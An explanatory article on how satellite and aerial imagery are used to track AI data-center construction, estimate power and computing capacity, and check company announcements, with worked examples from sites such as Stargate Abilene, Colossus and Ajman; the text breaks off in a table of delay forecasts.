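# Satellite Imagery and Remote Sensing of AI Data-Center Construction

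## What an AI data center looks like from above

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The computers use specialized chips, either graphics processors (GPUs), many of them made by Nvidia, or chips a company designs itself, such as Google's TPUs. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of these sites, counts several buildings as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. In late November 2026, the largest data center on its list was in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns the site, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. It had 1,037 megawatts (MW) of electrical power for its computers, enough for a city like San Diego. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since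 mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Companies say much more about what they plan to build than about what they have built so far, but satellites and aircraft can photograph the sites. From these photographs, analysts can work out how far construction has progressed, how much heat a site can shed, how much electricity it can use and, with less confidence, how much computing it can do.

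### Why the power leaves as heat

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, because they do almost no mechanical work and store very little energy. The heat comes from electrical resistance in their chips and wires. A hall of computers drawing 100 MW must therefore remove nearly 100 MW of heat for as long as they run.

An AI data center produces that heat in a very small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of a standard Nvidia rack, the NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall that covers about half a square meter of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in other data centers commonly draw about 10. Air cannot carry off heat at the NVL72's density, so operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which flows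 out of the hall to machinery that releases the heat outdoors.

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit that blows outside air over its coils, and from above it looks like a box with many small fans. At sites with cooling towers, an indoor chiller moves the heat into a separate loop of water that runs out to the tower. There, a few large fans pull air through the water, and some of it evaporates, which cools the rest. A dry cooler is a radiator with fans that works without refrigeration or evaporation. Air-cooled chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers all need open air, so the most informative equipment on the site usually stands where a satellite can photograph it.

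### The parts of a campus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study by a trained imagery analyst, describes the data halls as the largest buildings on the site, with flat or gently sloping roofs that are often white or pale to reflect the sun. A much smaller office building tends to stand near the entrance and the parking lot.

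Cooling units line the walls of the halls or cover their roofs. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each stand in rows beside the buildings. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has cooling towers instead, and each tower on one of its buildings has two fans that are 5.5 meters across.

Rows of thinner boxes without fans also stand close to the halls, evenly spaced and all facing the same way. These are backup generators, usually diesel, which take over when the main power supply fails. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them.

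Grid power arrives at a substation, where transformers lower its voltage for use on site. In the United States, the substation is normally an open gray yard with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and overhead cables. A similar yard without transformers is probably a switchyard, which reroutes power at the same voltage. Builders in China often put the substation inside a plain rectangular building, as do some in the United Arab Emirates, where the heat is a reason to keep the equipment indoors. An analyst used to American sites could easily miss these indoor substations.

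Some campuses also have behind-the-meter generation, meaning their own power plant that supplies the site without using the public grid. These plants usually have gas turbines, which are bigger than backup generators and have exhaust stacks that look like circles from above. Many sites have no such plant because their power comes from a station miles away.

Nearly all of these features are visible at Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. In an image from October 2025, the Federation of American Scientists identified a large white-roofed main building, three substations, 12 gas turbines, rows of backup generators and a big parking lot to the west. Unusually, the site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

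A warehouse can have the same roof and footprint as a data center. If an image shows only trucks and loading areas along the building's edges, the building is probably a warehouse. Factories are harder to distinguish from data centers, since a factory may well have a substation and some have cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* tests for the combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

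The test has exceptions. Amazon's standard cloud data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. A small data center may occupy part of an ordinary office or industrial building. A substation across the road may serve a different customer, so an analyst has to check whether each piece of equipment belongs to the site.

### Power, heat and computing: the units

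A figure in megawatts means little until one knows what it measures. IT power is the electrical power available to the servers and network equipment. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, losses in converting the current, and lighting. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak PUE, short for power usage effectiveness:

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.2 needs 120 MW of facility power. The extra 20 MW is used for everything except computing. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. At 1.4, the same computers would need 140 MW of facility power.

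Ordinary PUE, the figure companies usually publish, is the same ratio for energy averaged over time. It tends to be lower because it averages the hottest days, when a site needs the most cooling, with cooler ones. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Using that figure in the formula above would probably underestimate the power connection a site needs.

Cooling capacity is the most heat that the site's cooling equipment can remove, also measured in megawatts. It is higher than IT power because power supplies and lights add some heat to what the computers give off, but lower than facility power because the electricity that drives outdoor fans and compressors never enters the hall.

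These figures are all capacities, which sites seldom reach. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because some machines are idle or need maintenance.

For computing, the common unit is the H100-equivalent: the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format that most leading training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. One H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so

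H100-equivalents = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Stargate Abilene shows how the units relate. For March 2026, when two of its buildings were running, Epoch AI estimated 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, for a peak PUE of 1.4. It estimated the chips' theoretical maximum performance from data sheets at 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 255,000 H100-equivalents, though real software achieves less.

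### From a picture to computing capacity

No photograph from above shows a chip in a finished building. Analysts get from one to the other by a chain of inference:

image → equipment count → heat or power → chips → computing capacity

Analysts count the cooling units, generators or transformers at a site and use their number and size to estimate how much heat the site can remove or how much electricity it can take in. From this they estimate the power available to the IT equipment. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, to estimate the number of chips, then multiply by the performance of one chip to estimate computing capacity. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team tries to establish power first because it can then work out both computing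 capacity and cost, and that cooling equipment is a useful clue to power.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for that site, estimates 237 MW of IT power from satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and regulatory filings. It then assumes a mix of four kinds of Google TPU to convert that power into about 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as the user, but labels this as speculative.

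The uncertainty grows at every step. In a sharp image, the equipment count should be nearly exact if the analyst has correctly identified the type of equipment. Converting that count into power is less certain, and Epoch AI reckons that four out of five of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The chip type adds further uncertainty because Epoch AI usually infers it from what the owner has been buying, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

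Wrong assumptions about a site's hardware can cause large errors in estimates of its computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, New Carlisle, Indiana, had more IT power than Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis (1,037 MW against 946 MW), but less computing capacity (818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,112,000). That is about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent at New Carlisle and 850 at Colossus 2. An analyst who knew a site's exact power but assumed the wrong one of these two hardware mixes would misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of about 1.5. If the power estimate were also off by a factor of 1.4 in the same direction, the combined error would be a factor of about two.

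Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that imagery cannot show indoor hardware, but defends it as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz are still right about chip type, but their case is weaker on power, because much of the equipment that limits a site's power is outdoors. That equipment indicates how much power the site could use, not how much it actually uses. Analysts rarely rely on images alone. They usually combine them with permits, utility filings, company statements and other material that anyone can obtain or buy, a practice known as open-source analysis.

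### Who does this work

Epoch AI opened its database to the public in November 2025 with 13 American sites (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). A year later, the database had 96 sites and covered, by Epoch AI's estimate, a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. Denain's reason for making it public is that insiders already have proprietary data, while most other people who argue about AI do not. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, focused more on whether company announcements match what is on the ground. The author of its study had also worked on Epoch AI's database and used material collected for it, so the study is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI.

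The commercial counterpart is SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, which the research firm sells to cloud companies, equipment makers and investors. SemiAnalysis follows more than 5,000 data centers through property records, permits, records requests and satellite images, and software does part of the image analysis. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a case that shows what investors get for their money. The developer Core Scientific had promised the cloud company CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. An image from late October showed several buildings at its site in Denton, Texas, without any chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients of a delay. This is the seller's own account of its success, but the inference is sound because a data hall cannot run without cooling.

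Investors have reason to look beyond press releases. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) describes markets that price in announced capacity instead of delivered capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the Financial Times used satellite analysis from the data company SynMax to question the schedules of projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies denied the delays.

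Local campaigners want evidence about pollution. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines at Colossus. That April, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, released aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines, according to its own chronology, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit, then issued one for 15 in July.

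Governments have the best satellites but disclose the least about their use. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency buys analysis of commercial satellite images to track infrastructure and economic activity worldwide, though its announcement of that program does not mention data centers. Civilian agencies still ask data-center operators for information. In March 2026, the US Energy Information Administration launched voluntary pilot studies of data-center energy use, for which it had identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area.

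If states ever agreed to limit large AI data centers, each would want to check the others' compliance without relying on their word or on permission to enter their buildings. Overhead images could help, because a campus that needs hundreds of megawatts needs cooling and power equipment that is hard to hide.

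## What satellite images can resolve, how often and in what weather

How much an analyst can learn from a picture of a data center depends mostly on its ground sample distance, the width on the ground of one image pixel. Dividing an object's width by that distance gives the number of pixels it spans:

Pixels across = object width ÷ ground sample distance

The 5.5 m cooling-tower fans at Google's Omaha site are about 18 pixels wide at 30 cm resolution, 11 at 50 cm, 2 at 3 m and about half a pixel at 10 m. The fans on an air-cooled chiller, roughly 1 m across, are about 3 pixels wide at 30 cm. The table adds a backup generator and a data hall, using round figures for their widths.

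| Object | 10 cm pixels | 30 cm | 50 cm | 3 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller fan, 1 m | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Backup generator, 3 m wide | 30 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Cooling-tower fan, 5.5 m | 55 | 18 | 11 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Data hall, 100 m wide | 1,000 | 333 | 200 | 33 | 10 |

### Detecting, recognizing and counting

Detecting an object means noticing that something is there, while recognizing it means telling what kind of thing it is, such as a chiller rather than a generator. In 1958, the US Army engineer John Johnson derived a rule of thumb from tests with human observers. It works out to about two pixels across an object for an even chance of detecting it and about eight for an even chance of recognizing it. By that rule, an analyst could recognize a cooling-tower fan at 50 cm per pixel but would barely detect it at 3 m per pixel.

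Counting objects depends on the spacing between them as well as their size. A row of fans is a repeating pattern of dark openings and pale metal, and each repeat must span more than two pixels or the fans merge. If fans 1 m wide stand 1.1 m apart, center to center, the pattern repeats every 3.7 pixels at 30 cm resolution and every 2.2 pixels at 50 cm. In theory 50 cm is just enough, but blur from the optics, the air and the satellite's motion eliminates that small margin in practice.

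Published advice is roughly consistent with this arithmetic. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 cm or finer for identifying a data center's main features, but finds that chiller fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm. Epoch AI recommends 30 cm or finer for counting the fans, which is slightly less strict. With three pixels to a fan, the result probably depends on the light and haze that day. Epoch AI's published close-ups of the chillers at Abilene and the towers at Omaha come from Vexcel, which photographs from aircraft that fly low enough for much smaller pixels. Analysts can buy such pictures for Texas or Nebraska, but for a site in China they would normally have to rely on satellites.

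Coarse images can still show that construction has begun, even when they can't show what is being built. In October 2024, a free image with 10 m pixels showed the outline of a new site at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a dark line inside it. The Federation of American Scientists took the line as a sign of disturbed ground, which matched an announcement by the developer, Khazna, that work had begun. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

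An image's advertised pixel size can be smaller than the pixels the satellite recorded. Airbus's older Pléiades satellites record pixels of about 70 cm, which the company resamples to 50 cm, and other sellers use software to turn 30 cm images into 15 cm ones. The processed images are easier to look at, but an analyst should not assume the camera recorded a fan that appears only after processing.

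### The satellites on offer

Three companies supply most of the paid images in this field. Planet Labs, in San Francisco, operates more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. The other two are Airbus, which is European, and Vantor, an American company called Maxar Technologies until 2025. The European Union's Copernicus program gives away the images from its Sentinel satellites. The pixel sizes and revisit times below are the operators' ratings and assume good conditions.

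| System | Pixel size | Revisit time | Price | What it shows at a data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days with two satellites | Free | Land clearing, large roofs |
| Planet's PlanetScope | 3–5 m | About a day | Subscription | Earthworks, roads, each hall's outline |
| Planet's SkySat and Pelican | About 50 cm | A day or less, to order | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Generators, substations, cooling-tower fans |
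| Airbus's Pléiades and Pléiades Neo | 50 cm and 30 cm | About a day, to order | Same range | The same; some chiller fans at 30 cm |
| Vantor's WorldView satellites | About 30 cm for the sharpest | Several chances a day in the best-covered places | Same range | The same, with some chiller fans |
| Very-low-orbit satellites (Albedo) | 10 cm by design | Depends on a fleet not yet built | No settled price | Chiller fans, clearly |
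| Sentinel-1 radar | About 20 m | 6 days with two satellites | Free | Large new structures, in any weather |
| Commercial radar (Iceye, Umbra, Capella) | 25–50 cm in fine modes | A day or less, to order | Usually by quotation | Walls, steel frames and changes, in any weather |

The same telescope takes sharper images from a very low orbit, since at half the height each pixel covers half the width on the ground. But the thin air there drags on the satellite, which must keep firing its thrusters to stay up. The American company Albedo launched its first such satellite, Clarity-1, in March 2025. It was built to take 10 cm images, but faults in the pointing system kept it from demonstrating them.

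Planet is replacing its SkySats with newer satellites called Pelicans, which it also sells outright. It launched a Pelican with 50 cm resolution for the Swedish armed forces in May 2026, four months after signing the contract, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue, with 20% boost in commercial* (2026). A government that wants to watch foreign data centers without another country's permission can therefore buy several satellites of its own fairly quickly, for about $100 million in total.

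### Archive images and new orders

An analyst can buy an existing image or pay for tasking, which means ordering a new one from a satellite operator. Epoch AI does both, mostly through SkyWatch, a marketplace that resells images from Vantor, Airbus and others. The Federation of American Scientists notes that archive images are easier to get. But a high-resolution image of a site on the right day exists only if someone had a reason to take it. PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 routinely photograph nearly all land, so their archives include images of sites from before anyone suspected that data centers would be built there.

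A recent, sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest rate, $15 per square kilometer, an image of a 3 km² campus would cost $45, but sellers usually set a minimum area. With a common minimum of 25 km², it costs $375. Monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would then cost $432,000 a year, even at the lowest rate. This expense is a good reason to monitor sites with free images and buy a sharp one only when the roofs are on and the cooling equipment is likely to have arrived.

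### Viewing angle and shadow

Satellites achieve daily revisits partly by viewing sites at an angle. This stretches the pixels, because the satellite is farther from the site and its line of sight meets the ground at a slant. If we ignore the Earth's curvature, a pixel grows by a factor of 1/cos θ in one direction and 1/cos² θ in the other, where θ is the tilt from straight down. At 30 degrees, a 30 cm pixel becomes about 35 by 40 cm. At 45 degrees, it becomes about 42 by 60 cm, and a 1 m chiller fan spans about two pixels by less than two, so the daily images an operator advertises may well be useless for counting fans.

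Buildings also appear to lean in a slanted view. The roof appears shifted by the building's height times tan θ, so a hall 20 m tall, seen from 30 degrees off vertical, hides a strip of ground about 11.5 m wide on its far side. Chillers and generators often stand in that strip. A second image from the opposite side usually shows them.

Shadows hide equipment too, particularly in winter. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 20 m wall casts a shadow about 35 m long. Analysts can turn this to advantage, since

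Height = shadow length × tan(sun's elevation)

and the date and time of the image fix the sun's elevation. Shadows also give away thin objects that are hard to see from directly above. At Colossus, the steel frames of the substations can throw stark shadows across the gray yard, and the Federation of American Scientists used the curved shadows beside the gas turbines to help identify them.

### Waiting for a clear pass

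Revisit time is the interval between chances to take a picture, and cloud spoils many of those chances. Suppose that the sky over a site is clear on a fraction p of passes and that each pass is independent of the others. The chance of getting no clear image in n passes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of satellite passes are clear over a desert site and 20 percent over a site in the humid tropics. After five passes, the chance of having no clear image is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, in the desert and 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, in the tropics. To be 95 percent sure of a clear image, an analyst needs 3 passes over the desert site and 14 over the tropical one. That takes three days in the desert and two weeks in the tropics with a satellite that passes daily, or about two weeks and ten weeks with Sentinel-2, which passes every five days.

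The real wait is longer because cloudy days come in runs. If the tropical site is still clear on 20 percent of passes overall, but a cloudy day has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of 14 cloudy days in a row is 0.8 × 0.9¹³, or 20 percent, compared with 4 percent under the simple formula. A 95 percent chance of a clear image then requires 28 daily passes instead of 14. If only 5 percent of days are clear in a rainy season, a month of daily passes has a 21 percent chance of yielding no clear image, even if cloudy days don't come in runs.

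Adding satellites helps less than one might expect, because most imaging satellites cross a given place at about the same local time, often in mid-morning. Three satellites passing on the same morning may all photograph the same bank of cloud. Passes at other hours help more where cloud follows a daily pattern.

The relevant p is the chance of a clear view of the campus, which may be 2 km wide in a frame many times larger. Sellers commonly treat an order as filled if cloud covers less than about 15 percent of the frame, but that cloud can still hide the chillers. A mostly cloudy frame may also have a gap over the campus, so it is worth checking the preview before buying or rejecting an image.

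### What radar recovers

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes, so it works without sunlight, and the pulses pass through cloud. The satellite combines echoes from many points along its path to get the resolution of an antenna much longer than it could carry. Flat surfaces such as roads and calm water look dark because they reflect the pulses away from the satellite. Metal frames, and corners where a wall meets the ground, look bright because they reflect the pulses back.

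Radar is therefore useful for detecting a new wall or steel frame during weeks of cloud. Comparing two radar images taken from the same position reveals changes, sometimes very small ones. According to CJR, the investigative group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar data to map damage in Iran and the Gulf when American companies cut off images of the region in 2026. Radar should detect new buildings at least as easily as destroyed ones.

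Radar would probably show an analyst that rows of equipment had arrived, but not how many fans they had or whether the equipment was for cooling or backup power. This is an inference from how radar works. Chillers and generators are both metal boxes, and both appear in a radar image as clusters of bright points. Grainy noise called speckle obscures fine detail, so a 25 cm radar image shows much less than a 25 cm photograph. Tall structures also appear to fall toward the satellite and can cover the equipment beside them. The Federation of American Scientists still lists radar among the sensors that researchers should try on data centers, along with thermal infrared imaging, which records heat at a much coarser resolution.

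### Government satellites

The resolution of American spy satellites is secret, but outsiders have a fair idea of it from two events. In August 2019, President Trump posted a photograph of a damaged launch pad in Iran. Independent analysts matched the photograph to a pass by an American reconnaissance satellite and estimated that each pixel covered about 10 cm of ground or less, compared with about 30 cm in the best commercial images at the time. In 2012, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, gave NASA two unused space telescopes with mirrors 2.4 m across.

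A mirror's width sets a limit on sharpness, because light spreads as it passes through any opening. The smallest detail that a telescope can separate is about

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter

In theory, a 2.4 m mirror at a distance of 250 km can resolve details about 6 cm across in green light (500 nanometers). It is not public whether the satellites in use today have mirrors of that size, and the air blurs the image somewhat, but the calculation fits the 2019 photograph.

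With 10 cm pixels, a chiller fan is 10 pixels wide, so fans are easy to count. An analyst might also be able to recognize the chiller model and look up its rating. Even at this resolution, the images don't show what is under the roof. Clouds block these cameras too, which is one reason governments also operate radar satellites.

### Limits on who gets the images

The resolution of commercial satellite images depends on law as well as on the camera. American operators have needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration since 1992, and the license terms used to limit how sharp the images they sold could be. The limit was 50 cm until 2014, when the government relaxed it to 25 cm, so that a chiller fan could span four pixels instead of two. A separate law bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign sources.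 In practice that limit was 2 m until 2020, when the government changed it to 40 cm.

The licenses also let the government order a company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. A 2020 revision of the rules narrowed the government's powers, partly because foreign satellites could by then supply much of the same material. The revision required any restriction to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

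Governments can also cut off a customer that depends on them. In 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial images that the US government had bought, after Trump paused intelligence and aid to the country. CJR reports that Vantor and other companies then saw more interest from governments in having their own space systems.

The longest interruption so far came during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 6, Planet announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. On March 11, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On April 4, it told customers it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, retroactive to March 9, because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so. It would make exceptions for urgent needs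 or the public interest, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. The hold covered Planet's sharp SkySat images and its coarser daily ones, according to KeepTrack.

Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, but the company was setting its own limits on who could order new images or buy old ones of places where American forces and their allies were operating. The difference between voluntary and government-requested limits may matter little in practice. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that the US government is these companies' largest customer, a point made by Ollie Ballinger, an analyst who wrote about the restrictions in the New York Times.

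Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said in June that people had misunderstood the policy. Alta Grove reports that he said core customers still had immediate access and the hold was mainly about publication. If so, the hold most affected people who publish their work, such as journalists and independent researchers.

By early July, Planet had restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). Some restrictions remained. In October, the image dealer Apollo Mapping reported in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that for six months it had been unable to deliver sharp images of certain zones, including some places in Europe and North America, though the zones had recently shrunk considerably. In November, Militarnyi still described access to Planet's images of the Middle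 East as only partly restored.

These restrictions were unrelated to data centers, but the Gulf states are building large ones. Khazna expected to finish the first phase at Ajman in December 2026, so the hold fell in the middle of construction. A delay harms construction monitoring less than it harms war reporting. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. A data center takes 18 to 30 months to build, so an image released four months late still shows when the roof went on. Unlike the gap left by a cloudy month, the gap left by a withheld image can be filled later. The delay would matter much more to a government that had to decide within weeks whether another state was breaking an agreement.

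Other suppliers provided some of the missing images. Sentinel images stayed free, and researchers bought others from Airbus and from dealers in Asia. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped showing. Even so, the US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could make it easier to withhold images.

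## Following construction through repeated images

A single image shows how far a site has come on a given day, and an analyst can compare a series of them to see how fast the work is going and check a company's dates against what has been built. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, from clearing the land to commissioning, when crews test the power, cooling and computers and bring them into service.

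| Stage | What changes in the image | Free 10 m images | Sharper images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare, graded soil replaces plants or sand | Usually enough | Add fences, vehicles and stores |
| Layout | Roads and the outlines of halls appear | Large outlines only | Clear at about 3 m |
| Foundations | Dark and pale layers cover the outlines | A change of color at most | Needed, about 50 cm |
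| Steel | Thin lines and their shadows stand on the slab | Rarely visible | Needed, about 50 cm |
| Roof | A large, even, often white surface covers the hall | Usually enough | Show any gaps |
| Cladding | Walls close the sides | Not visible | Visible only from an angle |
| Cooling and substation | Rows of boxes, fans and transformers appear | At best, the empty yard | Needed, 30 to 50 cm |
| Commissioning | Little or nothing | Not visible | Need other evidence, such as heat |

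Epoch AI accordingly uses free Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing and new buildings.

The buildings on a large campus are rarely all at the same stage. Builders may be roofing the first hall while still grading land for the fifth, so an analyst has to date each building separately. Some projects also skip the early stages. For Colossus, xAI converted an existing warehouse, as Knuhtsen and colleagues note, so there was no shell construction for an analyst to date.

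### Dating an event between two images

Satellites seldom catch the day on which work starts. An analyst knows only that it started after the last image without it and before the first image with it. Taking the midpoint as the estimate limits the error to half the gap:

Largest error = (first date with − last date without) ÷ 2

Stargate Shackelford is a ten-building campus in Texas that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), steel framing had just started on Building 1 on January 18, 2026, and roofing was under way by April 14. Those two observations alone place the start of roofing somewhere in an 86-day gap, so an estimate at the midpoint, March 2, could be off by up to 43 days.

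Sentinel-2 images could probably narrow that gap to a week or two, because a roof is visible at 10 m resolution, but they couldn't do the same for chillers. How precisely the arrival of cooling equipment can be dated depends on how often someone bought a sharper image, and in July Epoch AI listed only two of Shackelford.

The gaps between images add up when an analyst measures how long a stage took. If the stage started during a 10-day gap and ended during an 86-day gap, its longest possible duration is 96 days more than its shortest.

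People also disagree about what counts as the start of construction. Epoch AI dates the first clearing at Shackelford to August 1, 2025, while Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power projects, dates it to September. Vantage didn't announce that it had broken ground until December, according to w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025). An analyst who measured from that announcement would understate the construction time by about four months.

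### Looking inside before the roof closes

After a data hall's foundations are laid and before its roof goes on, a satellite can photograph the inside. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold, and then its capacity from the number of rows, but its study does not try this on a real site. The approach is probably better for counting halls than racks, since an operator can rearrange racks later but can't easily move a foundation.

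Analysts have only a short time to image a building's steel frame before roofing begins. On Building 1 at Shackelford, less than three months passed between the first steel and the start of roofing. An analyst who discovers a site later can see this stage only if an archive holds a sharp image from that period.

### What Khazna announced at Ajman

Khazna is the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa. In October 2024 it announced a 100 MW site at Ajman, with 20 data halls of 5 MW each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with images from May 2024 to November 2025.

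An image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, so some kind of work had begun before Khazna announced on October 15 that it had broken ground. An image from October 14 supports the announcement.

Khazna's announcement on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete was wrong, at least in the ordinary meaning of the words. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and a large stretch of bare ground at the eastern end. That image is 18 days older than the announcement, which leaves a little doubt, but later images remove it. In late May and June, builders were still laying pale material, probably concrete, over a dark base layer. On August 22 the steel was nearing completion, but part of the eastern end still had none, so the announcement was at least four months early.

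The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The steel might have been complete in a factory, for instance, but few readers would have understood the announcement that way. By November 13, a free Sentinel-2 image showed significant progress on the roof.

Khazna's completion date also moved. The company first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but the April 2025 announcement gave December 2026 for the first phase, at least five quarters later. Counted from October 2024, the usual build time of 18 to 30 months gives a completion date between April 2026 and April 2027. The revised date falls inside that range and the original was seven months too early, so the usual build time would have given a better forecast than the company's first estimate.

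### How long it takes to reach a gigawatt

Epoch AI measures build times for the biggest American campuses from three dates. The first is the start of visible clearing or construction. The second is the first operation, for which it looks for evidence of a live electrical load or a finished building with its equipment. Without direct evidence, it allows 150 days after the roof for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and waits longer if cooling or power equipment is missing:

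First operation = the later of (roof completion + 150 days) and (cooling and power in place)

The third date is when facility power reaches 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) puts the median time from clearing to that point at 2 to 2.5 years. The time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years across sites, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

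These figures are rough. Few sites have reached 1 GW, and Epoch AI calls the median unproven as a guide to future projects. Evidence is also intermittent, so a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when a permit or image first shows it above 1 GW. Companies also use "operational" both for a site that is drawing power and for one whose computers are online.

### The pause at Fairwater

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, did not follow a typical construction schedule. In January 2025, Microsoft paused work on the second phase, and Epoch AI concluded that it would take longer than planned. Repeated images can show that the ground has stopped changing, but not why. Microsoft explained that it was evaluating the scope of the phase and recent changes in technology, according to ENR's *Microsoft Pauses Construction of Portions of $3.3B Wisconsin Data Center*.

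Construction continued after the pause. By May 15, 2026, the shell of Building 2 looked almost complete, and builders had regraded the land to the northwest for a new design with nine more buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The first data center there opened in June, according to Data Center Map's *Microsoft Fairwater 1 Campus*. In July, Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 369 MW of IT power and projected that it would reach 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028.

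### The SynMax study of delays

SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images for the energy and shipping industries, has tried to measure delays across the United States. Rafe Rosner-Uddin and three colleagues reported its findings in the Financial Times in mid-April 2026. According to Delfineo's summary for investors, *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), nearly 40 percent of projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, and more than 60 percent of those due in 2027 had not begun construction.

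SynMax follows more than 2,600 projects at over 680 locations, according to its post *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress*. One location can hold several projects, such as separate buildings on a campus. The company's post about the newspaper's findings gives no count of the projects due in 2026, so the 40 percent can't be converted to a number of sites or megawatts.

Tom's Hardware describes a study that checked images against permits, company statements and interviews. But SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes the company's own analysis as purely observational, with no interviews or permits, so the newspaper probably did the checking. SynMax records when builders clear the land and when the first structure goes up, then forecasts an opening date from the history of earlier projects. It published four examples, with observations up to April 23, 2026:

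| Project | Clearing | First structure | Proposed opening | SynMax's median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | Sept 3, 2025 | Mar 3, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | Apr 20, 2027 |
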